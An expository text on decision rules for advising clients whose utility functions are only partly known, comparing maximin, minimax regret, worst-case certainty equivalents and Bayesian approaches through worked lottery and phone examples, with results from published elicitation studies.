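The adviser can't tell from a floor of 0.686 whether another option could have been much better for the client. Maximum regret measures how much better another option could be. If it is zero, the chosen option is necessarily preferred to every other, and the adviser can stop asking questions. The adviser can also stop if it is small, because even complete knowledge of the client's preferences would not improve the choice by more than that amount. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), note that further answers can never raise the minimax regret, since they only remove functions from the set.

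Measuring regret is similar to measuring improvement over a benchmark, such as the client's current portfolio, except that the benchmark changes with the preference function. For each function, the benchmark is the available option that the function ranks highest.

Craig Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Ronen Brafman applied the regret rule to partly known utilities in 2001, in *UCP-Networks*. Earlier methods had used limits on the client's trade-offs to check whether one option was best under every utility function those limits allowed. The regret rule gives a recommendation even when no option passes that check. The three researchers considered the rule reasonable when the adviser has no probabilities for the different utility functions.

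Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, defend minimax regret more fully. Maximum regret is an upper limit on the expected loss, whatever probabilities one later assigns to the utility functions in the set. Such a limit may also satisfy procurement buyers, who aren't content with a choice that is good on average because they worry about missing out on savings even when the odds of that are low.

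Regret here means a loss of value, not an emotion. In the 1980s, economists proposed theories about people who anticipate feeling regret, and Boutilier and colleagues note that such theories can violate stochastic dominance. The minimax regret rule used here does not have this problem. If X is necessarily preferred to Y, then X loses no more than Y under any function in the set, so its maximum regret can't be higher. Its worst-case value can't be lower either, so neither rule ranks Y above X.

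The main complaint against maximin is that it can ignore large gains. Between lotteries A and B, it chooses B, which raises the lowest possible value from 0.40 to 0.45 but may lose the client 0.35. The best reply is that B is the right choice if falling below 0.45 would be a disaster and everything above it is a bonus. But an adviser who knows this about the client's preferences would do better to express it as a restriction on the utility function. Without such knowledge, ignoring regret seems to me a mistake.

 

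Savage had doubts about both versions. According to Boutilier and colleagues, he introduced minimax regret but could not defend it categorically, and in his 1972 preface he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statisticians who rely on long-run frequencies. By then he preferred personal probabilities. Boutilier and colleagues reply that it is hard to construct reasonable probabilities over the utility functions of many different users, and much easier to obtain limits on those functions.

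### What each rule gives up

Suppose a shop has to recommend a phone to a customer who cares mostly about either the camera or the battery, but the shop doesn't know which. Phone X has a very good camera, Y has a decent camera and battery, and Z has a huge battery and no camera. The first two columns of numbers are utilities.

| Phone | Camera customer | Battery customer | Maximum regret with X and Y on sale | Maximum regret with all three on sale |
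|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | – | 9 |

When the shop sells only X and Y, the minimax regret rule recommends X. If the shop adds Z, the rule recommends Y instead, although neither customer has changed their mind about X or Y. This violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option that nobody chooses should not reverse the choice between the others. A supplier could also manipulate the recommendation by adding a phone to the catalogue. The maximin rule recommends Y in both cases.

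One can reply that Z does affect the size of the mistake. With Z available, a battery customer who gets X loses 6 instead of 2. If the aim is to limit the loss relative to the best attainable option, the choice should depend on which options were attainable. The effect is also limited, because an option that isn't the best under any function in the set can't change the regret of the others. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of the condition to identify ambiguity from a person's choices.

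The maximin rule violates a different condition. Suppose a promotion gives the customer phone Z with probability one half, whatever the shop recommends, and the recommended phone otherwise. Recommending X is then worth 4.5 to the camera customer and 7 to the battery customer, while recommending Y is worth 3 and 8. The lowest value is 4.5 for X and 3 for Y, so the maximin rule switches from Y to X. Yet neither customer would let the promotion affect their choice between X and Y. The promotion halves the regrets for X and Y from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1.5, so the minimax regret rule still selects X between the two.

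An adviser therefore has to decide which condition matters more. The effect of adding Z may never arise in a shop with a fixed catalogue, but it is a serious weakness where suppliers can add options at will. Such comparisons of criteria go back at least to *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), an axiomatic study of choice under uncertainty.

An adviser who begins by removing every option that can't be anyone's favourite may remove the one that both rules would recommend. In the table, with all three phones on sale, both rules recommend Y, although it is neither customer's favourite.

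### Finding the option with the least regret

For an expected-utility maximiser, computing each pairwise regret takes one linear program, as does the test for necessary preference. Wang and Boutilier solve one program for each ordered pair of options, or 6,480 programs for 81 options. The calculation is simpler if the adviser has only separate upper and lower limits for the utility of each outcome. The worst utility function for choosing X over Y then gives an outcome its upper limit if Y is more likely to produce it, and its lower limit if X is more likely to.

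When preference functions are quasi-concave, a single function gives every option its worst-case value. The adviser cannot use it to find the greatest regret from choosing X over Y, because it makes Y as low as possible along with X. Finding that regret takes a function that is high at Y and low at X, and this function differs from pair to pair.

Many problems have too many options to list. A product with 20 features can have millions of versions, and each is a possible rival to every other. Boutilier and colleagues handle this with a technique called constraint generation, which considers only the rivals that turn out to matter:

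1. Start with a list containing one rival and a utility function.
2. Find the option whose largest regret against the list is smallest.
3. Let an imaginary adversary find the rival and utility function that would make the client regret this option most.
4. If this regret is no larger than the figure from step 2, stop. Otherwise, add the adversary's reply to the list and go back to step 2.

In the phone example, the list might start with X and the camera customer. Against this list, X has no regret, so step 2 selects it. The adversary replies with Z and the battery customer, which gives X a regret of 6. With both pairs on the list, Y has the smallest regret, 4. The adversary can't raise Y's regret above 4, so the search ends.

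The true minimax regret is at least the figure from step 2, because the list may be incomplete, and at most the figure from step 3, because the adviser could accept the current option. An adviser who runs out of time therefore still knows the range in which it lies.

The adversary's search can take up most of the computation. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the same technique to sequences of decisions in which each action affects the next situation. The technique needs few rounds there, but the adversary's problem has an integer variable for every combination of situation and action. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), Vayanos, Ye and colleagues study both rules to help a Los Angeles agency choose a policy for allocating scarce housing. When the agency must fix all its questions in advance, their exact method for maximin works with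 any set of policies, but their exact method for regret works only if the adviser can list the policies. They also find that the best questions depend on the rule.

### How quickly does regret fall?

Boutilier and colleagues tested their method on renting a car and buying a house. They kept the problems manageable by writing utility as a sum of small parts that each depend on a few features. For example, a large garden might be worth more with a fence, because the buyer could then have a pool.

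| | Car rental | House purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 26 | 20 |
| Possible combinations | 61,917,360,000 | 47,775,744 |
| Constraints generated | 63 | 7 |
| Time to find the recommendation | 15 seconds | 0.48 seconds |

The researchers then simulated an interview in which they asked users whether the utility of some combination of features was above a given number. An adviser can also phrase such a question as a choice between that combination and a gamble. The simulated users had randomly drawn utility functions and always answered correctly. The researchers averaged the results over 45 runs.

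For car rental, the maximum regret started at about 18% of the value of the best option. With the best questioning methods, it fell below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. For houses, it fell from 40% to below 5% after about 120 questions. Finding the exact minimax regret choice in the car problem took 83 seconds per question on average, but stopping the computation after five seconds gave questions that were almost as good.

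Boutilier and colleagues accept that 160 questions may be a lot for a typical consumer choice. They chose large problems to test the limits of the computation, and they argue that longer interviews are reasonable when more is at stake. The method allows direct comparisons between two products, but their experiments did not use them.

Wang and Boutilier compared the guaranteed limit on regret with the actual loss. In one test, run 40 times, a program bid for three goods on a user's behalf. There were 27 possible combinations of bids, and utilities lay between 0 and 1. With their best questioning method, the guaranteed limit fell below 0.1 within 20 questions on average. The actual loss was below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20.

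The guarantee was therefore quite pessimistic for these users. This is partly because the researchers drew each utility at random from its whole range, and randomly drawn functions are seldom close to the worst case. The experiments show that an adviser can compute minimax regret and reduce it by asking questions, but neither set included the maximin rule, so they give no evidence about which rule serves clients better.

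### A few extreme functions decide

Both rules depend only on the corners of the ambiguity set, and the utility functions in the middle have no influence, however plausible they are. An option's expected utility is linear in the utility function, and its regret is the largest of several linear expressions, so the worst case of either kind occurs at a corner.

In the example, the maximin choice depends on utility functions close to utility A. Suppose the client adds that a sure 0.5 is at least as good as a 75% chance of 1. This rules out utility A and raises the worst-case values to 0.75 for the sure option and 0.72 for the gamble, so the maximin rule now selects the sure option.

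The minimax regret choice depends on utility functions close to B. Suppose the client says instead that an 80% chance of 1 is at least as good as a sure 0.5. This rules out utility B and lowers the gamble's maximum regret from 0.2 to 0.064. The sure option's maximum regret is still 0.1, so the gamble is now the minimax regret choice.

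## Do the scale of utility and the Lipschitz bound change the choice?

Both rules compare values from different utility functions, and those values depend partly on the scale the adviser chooses for each function. Suppose the ambiguity set contains only utilities A, B and C, and the adviser multiplies every value of utility B by 0.4. A client with utility B still ranks all lotteries in the same order. But the lowest values are now 0.4 for the sure option and 0.32 for the gamble, so the maximin choice changes from the gamble to the sure option. The gamble's maximum regret falls from 0.2 to 0.08, below the sure option's 0.1, so the minimax regret choice changes from the sure option to the gamble.

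We can learn from a client's choices that the step from 0 to 0.3 matters more than the step from 0.3 to 1, but not whether 0.7 under one utility function is more than 0.6 under another. Taking a minimum across functions requires comparing values between them in this way. Necessary preferences avoid this problem because they never compare values from different functions.

Normalisation supplies the missing comparison. Once the adviser requires u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, nobody can multiply utility B by 0.4. But other reference points would have served as well. The table uses the full ambiguity set from the example and changes only the outcome that has a utility of 1. (The slope limit changes with the scale, so that it allows the same preferences in each row.)

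| Reference points | Sure 0.5, lowest value | Gamble, lowest value | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 | 0.643 | 0.686 | Gamble |
| u(0) = 0, u(0.8) = 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 | Gamble |
| u(0) = 0, u(0.5) = 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | Sure option |

Each number can be read as a chance. With u(0.5) = 1, the gamble's lowest value of 0.8 means that some client in the set finds the gamble only as good as an 80% chance of 0.5. The sure option has the value 1 for every client because the adviser chose it as a reference point, so its lowest value is also 1. The usual reference points are the best and worst possible outcomes, but the client's preferences give no reason to choose them over others.

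Wu and Xu's model of spending future income early has the same limitation. With a single utility function, the best plan doesn't depend on the function's scale, but the robust version takes the worst case over several functions, so their relative scales matter.

### Measuring against a benchmark

An adviser who guarantees an improvement over a benchmark Y, such as the client's current portfolio, is also choosing a normalisation. Wu and colleagues prove that taking the worst case of φ(X) − φ(Y) is the same as taking the worst case of φ(X) with every function set to 0 at Y. Subtracting φ(Y) from a function shifts it up or down without affecting the ranking, the client's answers or the Lipschitz bound, so Wu and colleagues' method works as before, with Y as the normalising prospect. Haskell and colleagues' benchmark version reduces to the ordinary worst case if Y is a constant outcome to which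 all the functions already give the same value.

A benchmark fixes the zero of the scale but not its unit. For the sure option and the gamble, the adviser can keep u(1) − u(0) = 1 as the unit and vary the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Sure 0.5, worst-case improvement | Gamble, worst-case improvement | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0.643 | 0.686 | Gamble |
| Sure 0.3 | 0.114 | 0.109 | Sure option |
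| Sure 0.5 | 0 | −0.200 | Sure option |
| The gamble | −0.100 | 0 | Gamble |

So someone who starts with 0.3 gets different advice from someone who starts with 0, although both choose between the same two options. With 0.3 as the benchmark, the worst utility function gives 0.3 a utility of 0.6, the most the slope limit allows, and then rises in a straight line to (1, 1). Under that function, the gamble is slightly worse than the sure option.

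If the benchmark is one of the available options, its worst-case improvement is 0. Another option can match or beat that only if it is necessarily preferred to the benchmark. This suits an adviser who wants to leave the client's money alone unless a change is certain to be an improvement, but it also favours whatever the client already owns. People often favour what they own even without an adviser. In the endowment effect, they ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. *Caution and reference effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) explains this by caution about uncertain trade-offs.

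The pairs of scores from the quasi-concave example show the same tendency. The table gives their worst-case values after the client's two answers, with the value 0 at three different prospects.

| Option | 0 at (10,10) | 0 at (3,3) | 0 at (2,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | −7 | 0 | −2 |
| (8,2) | −7 | 0 | −2 |
| (2,5) | −7.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

A client who already holds (2,5) should keep it, according to the last column, although it comes last when the adviser normalises at (10,10).

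No value in the table is above 0, and this is true in general, because the client states only that one prospect is "at least as good as" another. A function that gives every prospect the value 0 therefore fits all the answers, and every prospect that is necessarily preferred to the benchmark ties with it at 0. Wu and colleagues usually normalise with the best prospect in the questionnaire, which avoids such ties. When they do use a benchmark, they suggest treating it as a constraint. The adviser might, for example, maximise the expected return among the portfolios that are necessarily preferred to the client's current one. This problem is convex under the same conditions as before, provided that the quantity to maximise is concave in the decision.

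### Measuring in units of outcome

The adviser can also convert each expected utility back into a sure outcome before taking the minimum. For a utility function u, the certainty equivalent of a lottery X is

c(X, u) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

If the adviser replaces u with 100u + 7, the expected utility changes in the same way and the inverse function undoes the change. Each utility function can therefore have its own scale without affecting the result.

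In the example, the gamble is only as good as a sure 0.4 under utility B, and only as good as a sure 0.366 under another function in the set. That function rises with slope 2 to a utility of 0.732 at an outcome of 0.366, then runs straight to (1, 1). It gives 0.8 a utility of 0.916, so the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.916 = 0.732, the utility of a sure 0.366. No function that satisfies the assumptions gives a lower certainty equivalent. The sure 0.5 has a certainty equivalent of 0.5 under every function, so this rule picks the sure option, unlike the maximin rule on utilities.

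The worst-case certainty equivalent of X is the highest sure amount to which X is necessarily preferred, so it is easy to compute. For any amount c, a linear program can test whether E[u(X)] is at least u(c) for every function in the set, and the adviser can adjust c until the test only just succeeds. One of the formulations in *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete* maximises this quantity.

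The lowest expected utility and the lowest certainty equivalent can come from opposite kinds of client. Suppose the adviser knows only that the client's utility function is y^α, with α between 0.5 and 1. All these functions run from 0 to 1, and the lowest is the straight line, with α = 1. The maximin rule therefore selects the option that a client indifferent to risk would prefer. The lowest certainty equivalent comes from the most risk-averse client in the set, with α = 0.5. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 0.512 for that client, compared with 0.64 when α = 1.

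### Who would choose by the lowest certainty equivalent?

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) gives four conditions under which people rank lotteries this way. Three are standard: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and more money for certain is better than less. The fourth, negative certainty independence, keeps half of the independence condition. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, it must remain so after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. If the sure amount is better, mixing may reverse the order.

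This allows a common pattern of choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. More than half took the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so independence rules out this combination. Negative certainty independence rules out only the opposite combination, taking the 80% chance of 4,000 and then the 25% chance of 3,000.

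Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the common pattern with two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,904 under the first function and 3,026 under the second, so its lowest certainty equivalent is below the sure 3,000. When neither option is sure, x^0.8 gives the lower certainty equivalent for both lotteries, 535 for the 20% chance of 4,000 and 530 for the 25% chance of 3,000.

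They prove that the four conditions hold exactly when some set of strictly increasing utility functions represents the person's ranking by lowest certainty equivalents. One direction of the proof starts with the rankings between two lotteries that still hold when both are mixed in the same way with any third lottery. These rankings satisfy independence, so a set of utility functions represents them, as in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem. By the fourth condition, whenever the person finds a lottery at least as good as a sure amount, that ranking still holds after mixing, so all the functions agree on it. The lottery's certainty equivalent is therefore the highest sure amount that every function ranks no higher than the lottery, which is the lowest of their separate certainty equivalents.

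The evidence supports the general idea better than the exact condition. When the paper appeared in 2015, nobody had tested negative certainty independence in full, but several experiments had found that choices like Allais's become much less frequent when neither option is certain.

An adviser who believes a client chooses this way must also interpret the client's answers differently. Suppose the client would pay at most $3,500 for an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. If the client maximises expected utility with one unknown function, this answer puts the utility of $3,500 halfway between those of $0 and $10,000. A cautious client may instead have several functions in mind, with certainty equivalents from $3,500 to $4,500, and report only the lowest. The answer then rules out functions with a certainty equivalent below $3,500, but not those with a higher one.

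Certainty equivalents solve the problem of scale, but they favour sure outcomes, because adding utility functions to the set can lower the value of a lottery but never that of a sure amount. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that someone who is confident about fewer comparisons is also more risk-averse. Similarly, an adviser who uses certainty equivalents and knows little about a client will tend to recommend a safe option, such as a savings account.

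The client's answer in the example doesn't help with this. Accepting a sure 0.3 instead of the coin flip rules out some of the most risk-seeking utility functions, but the gamble's lowest certainty equivalent stays at 0.366. Only evidence that the client is willing to take risks can raise it. If the client also said that a 75% chance of 1 is at least as good as a sure 0.5, the lowest certainty equivalent would rise to 0.44.

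### When the adviser fixes one value

The meaning of the Lipschitz bound for the client depends on how the adviser normalises utility. In the quasi-concave method, the adviser fixes only one value, such as φ(10,10) = 0. Without the bound, if some function that fits the answers gives (3,3) the value −7, then 100 times that function also fits and gives it −700. Larger multiples give still lower values, so the worst-case value of (3,3) is minus infinity. The same is true of every prospect except those that no fitting function gives a negative value, whose worst-case value is 0. The adviser could therefore tell which prospects are necessarily as good as (10,10) but could not rank the rest.

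With a Lipschitz constant of C, the worst-case value of a prospect is at least −C times its largest shortfall from the normalising prospect on any score in any state. Wu and colleagues prove that the size of C doesn't affect the ranking. Multiplying a function with constant 1 by C gives a function with constant C, and dividing by C reverses this. Neither operation affects monotonicity, quasi-concavity, law invariance or the client's answers, and the normalising prospect keeps the value 0. The ambiguity set for C is therefore just the set for 1 with every function multiplied by C:

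R(C) = C · R(1), so ψ_C(X) = C · ψ₁(X)

The adviser only needs to know that some bound holds, but even that assumption rules out some familiar preferences. For a client with the utility function √x, a lottery that pays $0 or $100 with equal probability is worth $25. Adding one cent to the bad outcome raises that to about $25.50, an increase 50 times the amount added, and for smaller additions the ratio grows without limit. In practice the assumption excludes little, because replacing √x with √(x + ε) for a small enough ε preserves all the client's strict preferences among any finite list of prospects, and the new certainty equivalent satisfies a Lipschitz bound as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range.

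The units of the attributes matter more, because the invariance result does not cover them. Suppose the scores are job applicants' marks on two tests, and the employer starts marking the first test out of 5 instead of 10. The applicant with (10,10) now has (5,10), the one with (2,5) has (1,5), and the one with (3,3) has (1.5,3). With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the third applicant was ahead before the change, with a worst-case value of −7 against the second's −7.25. Now the second is ahead, with −5 against −7. Measuring distance by the largest change in any score assumes that a point on one test can matter as much as a point on the other, so the employer has to choose the units with that in mind. This problem doesn't arise when every outcome is an amount of money in the same currency.

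The bound also lets the adviser draw conclusions about prospects the client wasn't asked about. With the original marks, the client's answers guarantee that (1,9) is worth at least −7. The pair (0,8) is one point lower on each score, so the bound implies that it is worth at least −8, compared with −10 before the answers. Monotonicity alone wouldn't show this, because under it the guarantee holds only for prospects at least as good as (1,9). Without a bound, the value could fall by any amount from (1,9) to (0.99,8.99).

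A slope limit does the same for utility functions. If an adviser assumes only that more is better and that the slope is at most 2, then u(0.3) ≥ 0.5 implies that u(0.25) is at least 0.4. Without the limit, u(0.25) could be 0.

### When the adviser fixes two values

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the adviser can no longer multiply a utility function by C, because u(1) would become C. The slope limit is now a claim about the client's preferences, and the client could disagree with it. For example, a limit of 2 means that a small gain is never worth more than twice what a gain of that size is worth on average between 0 and 1.

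The table shows the effect of different slope limits in the example.

| Slope limit | Gamble's maximum regret | Gamble's worst-case certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | 0.087 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.200 | 0 |

Lowering the limit from 2 to 5/3 changes the minimax regret choice from the sure option to the gamble. The sure option's maximum regret is 0.1 in every case, but the gamble's depends on how large u(0.5) can be. By concavity, u(0.8) is at least 0.6 + 0.4u(0.5), so a client who gets the gamble loses at most 0.68u(0.5) − 0.48. Lowering the limit reduces the largest possible u(0.5) from 1 to 5/6, which reduces the maximum loss from 0.2 to 0.087. The choice changes at a limit of about 1.71.

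The maximin rule on utilities still picks the gamble because its worst case for both options is utility A, whose steepest slope is exactly 5/3. The rule based on certainty equivalents still picks the sure option.

An adviser who sets the limit too low may exclude the client's true utility function. For example, a limit of 5/3 excludes utility B. If B is the client's true function, the adviser takes the gamble with a guarantee that the client loses at most 0.087, but the client loses 0.2. The computation doesn't reveal the error, because many other functions still fit. With a limit below 5/3, no utility function can reach 0.5 at an outcome of 0.3, so the ambiguity set is empty and the adviser can see that the limit is too low.

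Setting the limit too high is safer but can make the results less useful. Above 2, the gamble's maximum regret stays the same, but its worst-case certainty equivalent keeps falling. With no limit, some client in the set would exchange the gamble for almost nothing, because their utility is already close to 1 for amounts just above 0. A higher limit also requires a finer grid when the adviser approximates utility functions with straight lines, and it can weaken guarantees about how quickly questioning converges.

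### Where could a value for the bound come from?

For some risk measures, the Lipschitz constant follows from another assumption, that adding a dollar in every state raises a prospect's value by at most one dollar. If the payoffs of X and Y differ by at most d dollars in every state, then by monotonicity X is worth no more than Y with d dollars added in every state, and so at most d dollars more than Y. The same holds with X and Y exchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Wu and colleagues give this result as one reason risk management specialists widely accept Lipschitz continuity.

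The assumption fails for many ordinary investors. A client with the utility function √x values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25. If both outcomes rise by $100, the value rises to about $145.70, an increase of $120.70, because this client minds the same risk less when richer. The example shows that measuring value in money doesn't by itself justify a constant of 1, although with only one fixed value, the adviser could use a larger constant and get the same ranking.

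When two values of the utility function are fixed, the adviser can replace the slope limit with a question. A limit of 2 implies that u(0.1) is at most 0.2, which means that the client finds a 20% chance of 1 at least as good as a sure 0.1. The adviser can ask whether this is true. If the client says yes, the slope is at most 2 beyond 0.1, because a concave function can't be steeper there than it was on average up to that point. The slope could still exceed 2 below 0.1, but that affects neither the gamble's maximum regret of 0.2 nor its worst-case certainty equivalent of 0.366.

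The limit of 5/3 also corresponds to a question. The client's first answer requires u(0.3) to be at least 0.5, and this limit forces it to be exactly 0.5. The adviser would be assuming that the client finds the coin flip exactly as good as a sure 0.3, although the client has said only that it is no better. The adviser could instead ask whether the coin flip is also at least as good as the sure 0.3. If the client says yes, the gamble's maximum regret is 0.087 without any slope limit, and the minimax regret rule can recommend the gamble based on the client's own answers.

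## How does the Bayesian approach differ, and what lies between?

The maximin and minimax regret rules ignore how plausible each function in the ambiguity set is. Utility B, for example, describes a client who gains nothing from outcomes above 0.5. Under the regret rule, the possibility of such a client rules out the gamble, even if the adviser has met a thousand clients and only one was like that. A Bayesian adviser would use that experience to judge how probable utility B is.

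### From a prior to a recommendation

The adviser starts with a prior, which gives each possible preference function a probability before the client has answered anything. The adviser also needs a model of how answers arise, that is, how likely a client with a given function is to give each answer. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior:

posterior(φ) ∝ prior(φ) × probability of the answers given φ

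The adviser then recommends the option X with the highest posterior expected value, the average of φ(X) weighted by the posterior. If the client never makes mistakes, the posterior is the prior restricted to the ambiguity set and rescaled.

If only utilities A and B are possible, and B has probability p, choosing the sure 0.5 over the gamble gains 0.2 with probability p and loses 3/70, or about 0.043, with probability 1 − p. The Bayesian adviser therefore chooses the sure option when p is above 3/17, or about 18%. This can happen even when utility A is more likely, because taking the gamble for a client with utility B loses almost five times as much as taking the sure option for a client with utility A.

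The recommendation can also depend on how the adviser models errors in the client's answers. Suppose the adviser starts with even odds between utilities A and B, and asks whether a sure 0.5 is at least as good as a 75% chance of 1. A client with utility B should say yes, and one with utility A should say no. The client says no. If clients never err, this rules out B, and the adviser takes the gamble. If one answer in five is wrong, B still has a probability of 20%, so the adviser takes the sure option.

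### One average function is enough

For an expected-utility maximiser, the adviser doesn't have to carry a whole distribution of utility functions through the calculation. Let ū(y) be the posterior mean of u(y). For an option that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ,

average over u of Σᵢ pᵢu(xᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢū(xᵢ)

because the order of averaging makes no difference. The Bayesian adviser therefore chooses as if for a single client with utility ū. When B has probability 3/17, ū(0.5) is 12/17 and ū(0.8) is 15/17, so the sure option and the gamble are both worth 12/17.

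If the client's answers contain no mistakes, ū also belongs to the ambiguity set, because that set is convex. The Bayesian's recommendation is then the best option for at least one utility function in the set.

The maximin and regret rules offer no such assurance. In the earlier shop example, the customer values phones X, Y and Z at 9, 6 and 0 if they care about the camera, and at 4, 6 and 10 if they care about the battery. If Y were instead worth 5 in both cases, both rules would still recommend it when all three phones are on sale. But a Bayesian who thinks the customer cares about the battery with probability q values X at 9 − 5q and Z at 10q. At least one of these values is always 6 or more, so Y is not the best choice under any prior.

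The shortcut fails for quasi-concave functions, because their average need not be quasi-concave. For example, an adviser who thinks max{y₁ − 5, 0} and max{y₂ − 5, 0} equally likely will prefer both (9,1) and (1,9) to their midpoint, (5,5), and no quasi-concave function ranks the three options that way. The average still fits the client's answers, is monotone and has the same Lipschitz bound, but it lies outside the ambiguity set. The best portfolio is also harder to find, because the prospects worth at least a given amount no longer form a convex set.

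### When the maximin choice is also a Bayesian choice

The maximin rule can give the same advice as a Bayesian prior that puts all its weight on the lowest utility function. This happens in the example with the sure option and the gamble, because utility A is the lowest function in the set at every point.

This holds more widely for expected-utility maximisers. Write V(x, u) for the expected utility of decision x under u. Suppose the decisions form a convex set, as when an investor divides money among assets, and V is concave in x. V is always linear in u, and the ambiguity set is convex. Under mild technical conditions, a minimax theorem then says that

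max over x of min over u of V(x, u) = min over u of max over x of V(x, u)

Call this common value v. Let x\* be the maximin decision, and let u\*, the least favourable utility, be the function under which the best attainable value is lowest. V(x\*, u\*) is at least v because x\* guarantees v under every function, and at most v because no decision does better than v under u\*. So x\* is the best decision for a client with utility u\*.

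The phone example shows why the set of decisions must be convex. With Y worth 5, the maximin rule guarantees 5, but the best attainable value is at least 6 under every prior. The shop can close this gap by recommending X with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3, which gives either customer 6 on average. This lottery is also a best choice under the least favourable prior, which assigns the battery customer a probability of 60%.

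Unlike a Bayesian's beliefs about customers, the least favourable prior depends on what the shop stocks. If the shop sold only X, that prior would put 100% probability on the customer caring about the battery. Adding Z to the catalogue lowers the probability to 60%.

For quasi-concave functions, linking the maximin option to a least favourable function doesn't require a minimax theorem, because the worst-case function ψ is in the ambiguity set and the maximin option is by definition the best one under ψ.

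### Two Bayesian systems

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a Bayesian system to help pregnant women decide whether to have a prenatal test for conditions such as Down's syndrome. The tests carried a risk of miscarriage, and the best decision depended heavily on how a woman felt about that risk and about having a child with the condition. Yet common practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

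The model had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. Chajewska and colleagues had 51 utility functions from an earlier study of pregnant women, and used four fifths of them to estimate a prior and the rest to test the program. Each question was a choice between a given outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program treated the answer as error-free and removed the part of the distribution that the answer ruled out. It then found the best strategy for the mean utilities. It stopped when the expected loss from following that strategy instead of the best one for the woman's true utility function fell below a threshold.

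The table shows the results for a looser and a tighter threshold. The ranges cover different ages of the mother, and utility runs from 0 to 1.

| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The program could manage with two to four questions for a problem with 108 outcomes only because the prior supplied the rest of the information about preferences. But under the looser threshold, one woman's loss was 0.28, the largest of all, which is as bad as lowering her chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst by 28 percentage points. The program stopped because it expected a small loss on average, but her actual loss was much larger. An adviser who limited the maximum regret would have had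 to ask her more questions.

A later system comes from market research. Sauré and Vielma (2019), in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, describe a product by a list of features that are either present or absent. A customer gives each feature a weight, and β is the list of weights. Faced with products x and y, the customer chooses x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (x − y)))

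so mistakes are common when the products are almost equally good and rare when one is much better. The prior over β is a normal distribution. The exact posterior is not normal, but Sauré and Vielma replace it after each answer with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariances. This is fast, because one answer carries information about only one combination of the weights, and it is accurate. In their tests, the resulting estimates were almost identical to those from the full Bayesian calculation.

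They compared their "ellipsoidal" method with three others based on sets of possible weights. The polyhedral method, which *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* introduced in 2004, keeps every list of weights that fits the answers and uses a central point of that set as its estimate. A probabilistic version assumes every answer has the same chance of being wrong. A robust version, by Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair, allows a fixed share of the answers to be wrong.

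The simulated customers chose between products with 12 features. The table gives the share of 100 further choices that each method predicted correctly, in the setting where customers differed a lot and often made mistakes. For the last column, Sauré and Vielma kept each method's questions and answers but recomputed the estimates with the full Bayesian calculation.

| Method | 4 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | 16 questions, Bayesian estimate |
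|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Polyhedral | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Robust | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The Bayesian method did best throughout, and the last column helps explain why. After 16 questions the robust method was 0.16 behind, but using a Bayesian estimate closed more than half of that gap. The rest came from asking less useful questions.

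The ellipsoidal method was worse at predicting market shares, with an average error of 0.15 after four questions, compared with 0.06 for the polyhedral method. A likely reason is that a Bayesian estimate based on few answers stays close to the prior mean, which makes customers look more alike than they are.

These tests favour the Bayesian side because the customers' preferences and answers followed exactly the prior and answer model that the ellipsoidal method assumed. They also measure only prediction, since none of the methods had to recommend a product, and the robust method used a central estimate instead of a worst case. Vayanos and colleagues, who work on worst-case recommendations, score their method by worst-case utility, regret and rank, whereas Chajewska and colleagues use expected loss to decide when to stop asking questions. A fair comparison would give a maximin adviser and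 a Bayesian adviser the same answers from the same clients, and report the average and worst results across clients.

### An average or a floor

A maximin adviser who takes the gamble can guarantee each client an expected utility of at least 0.686, provided the client's utility function is in the ambiguity set. A Bayesian adviser who takes the sure option can guarantee each client only 0.643, but achieves a higher average across clients if the prior is right.

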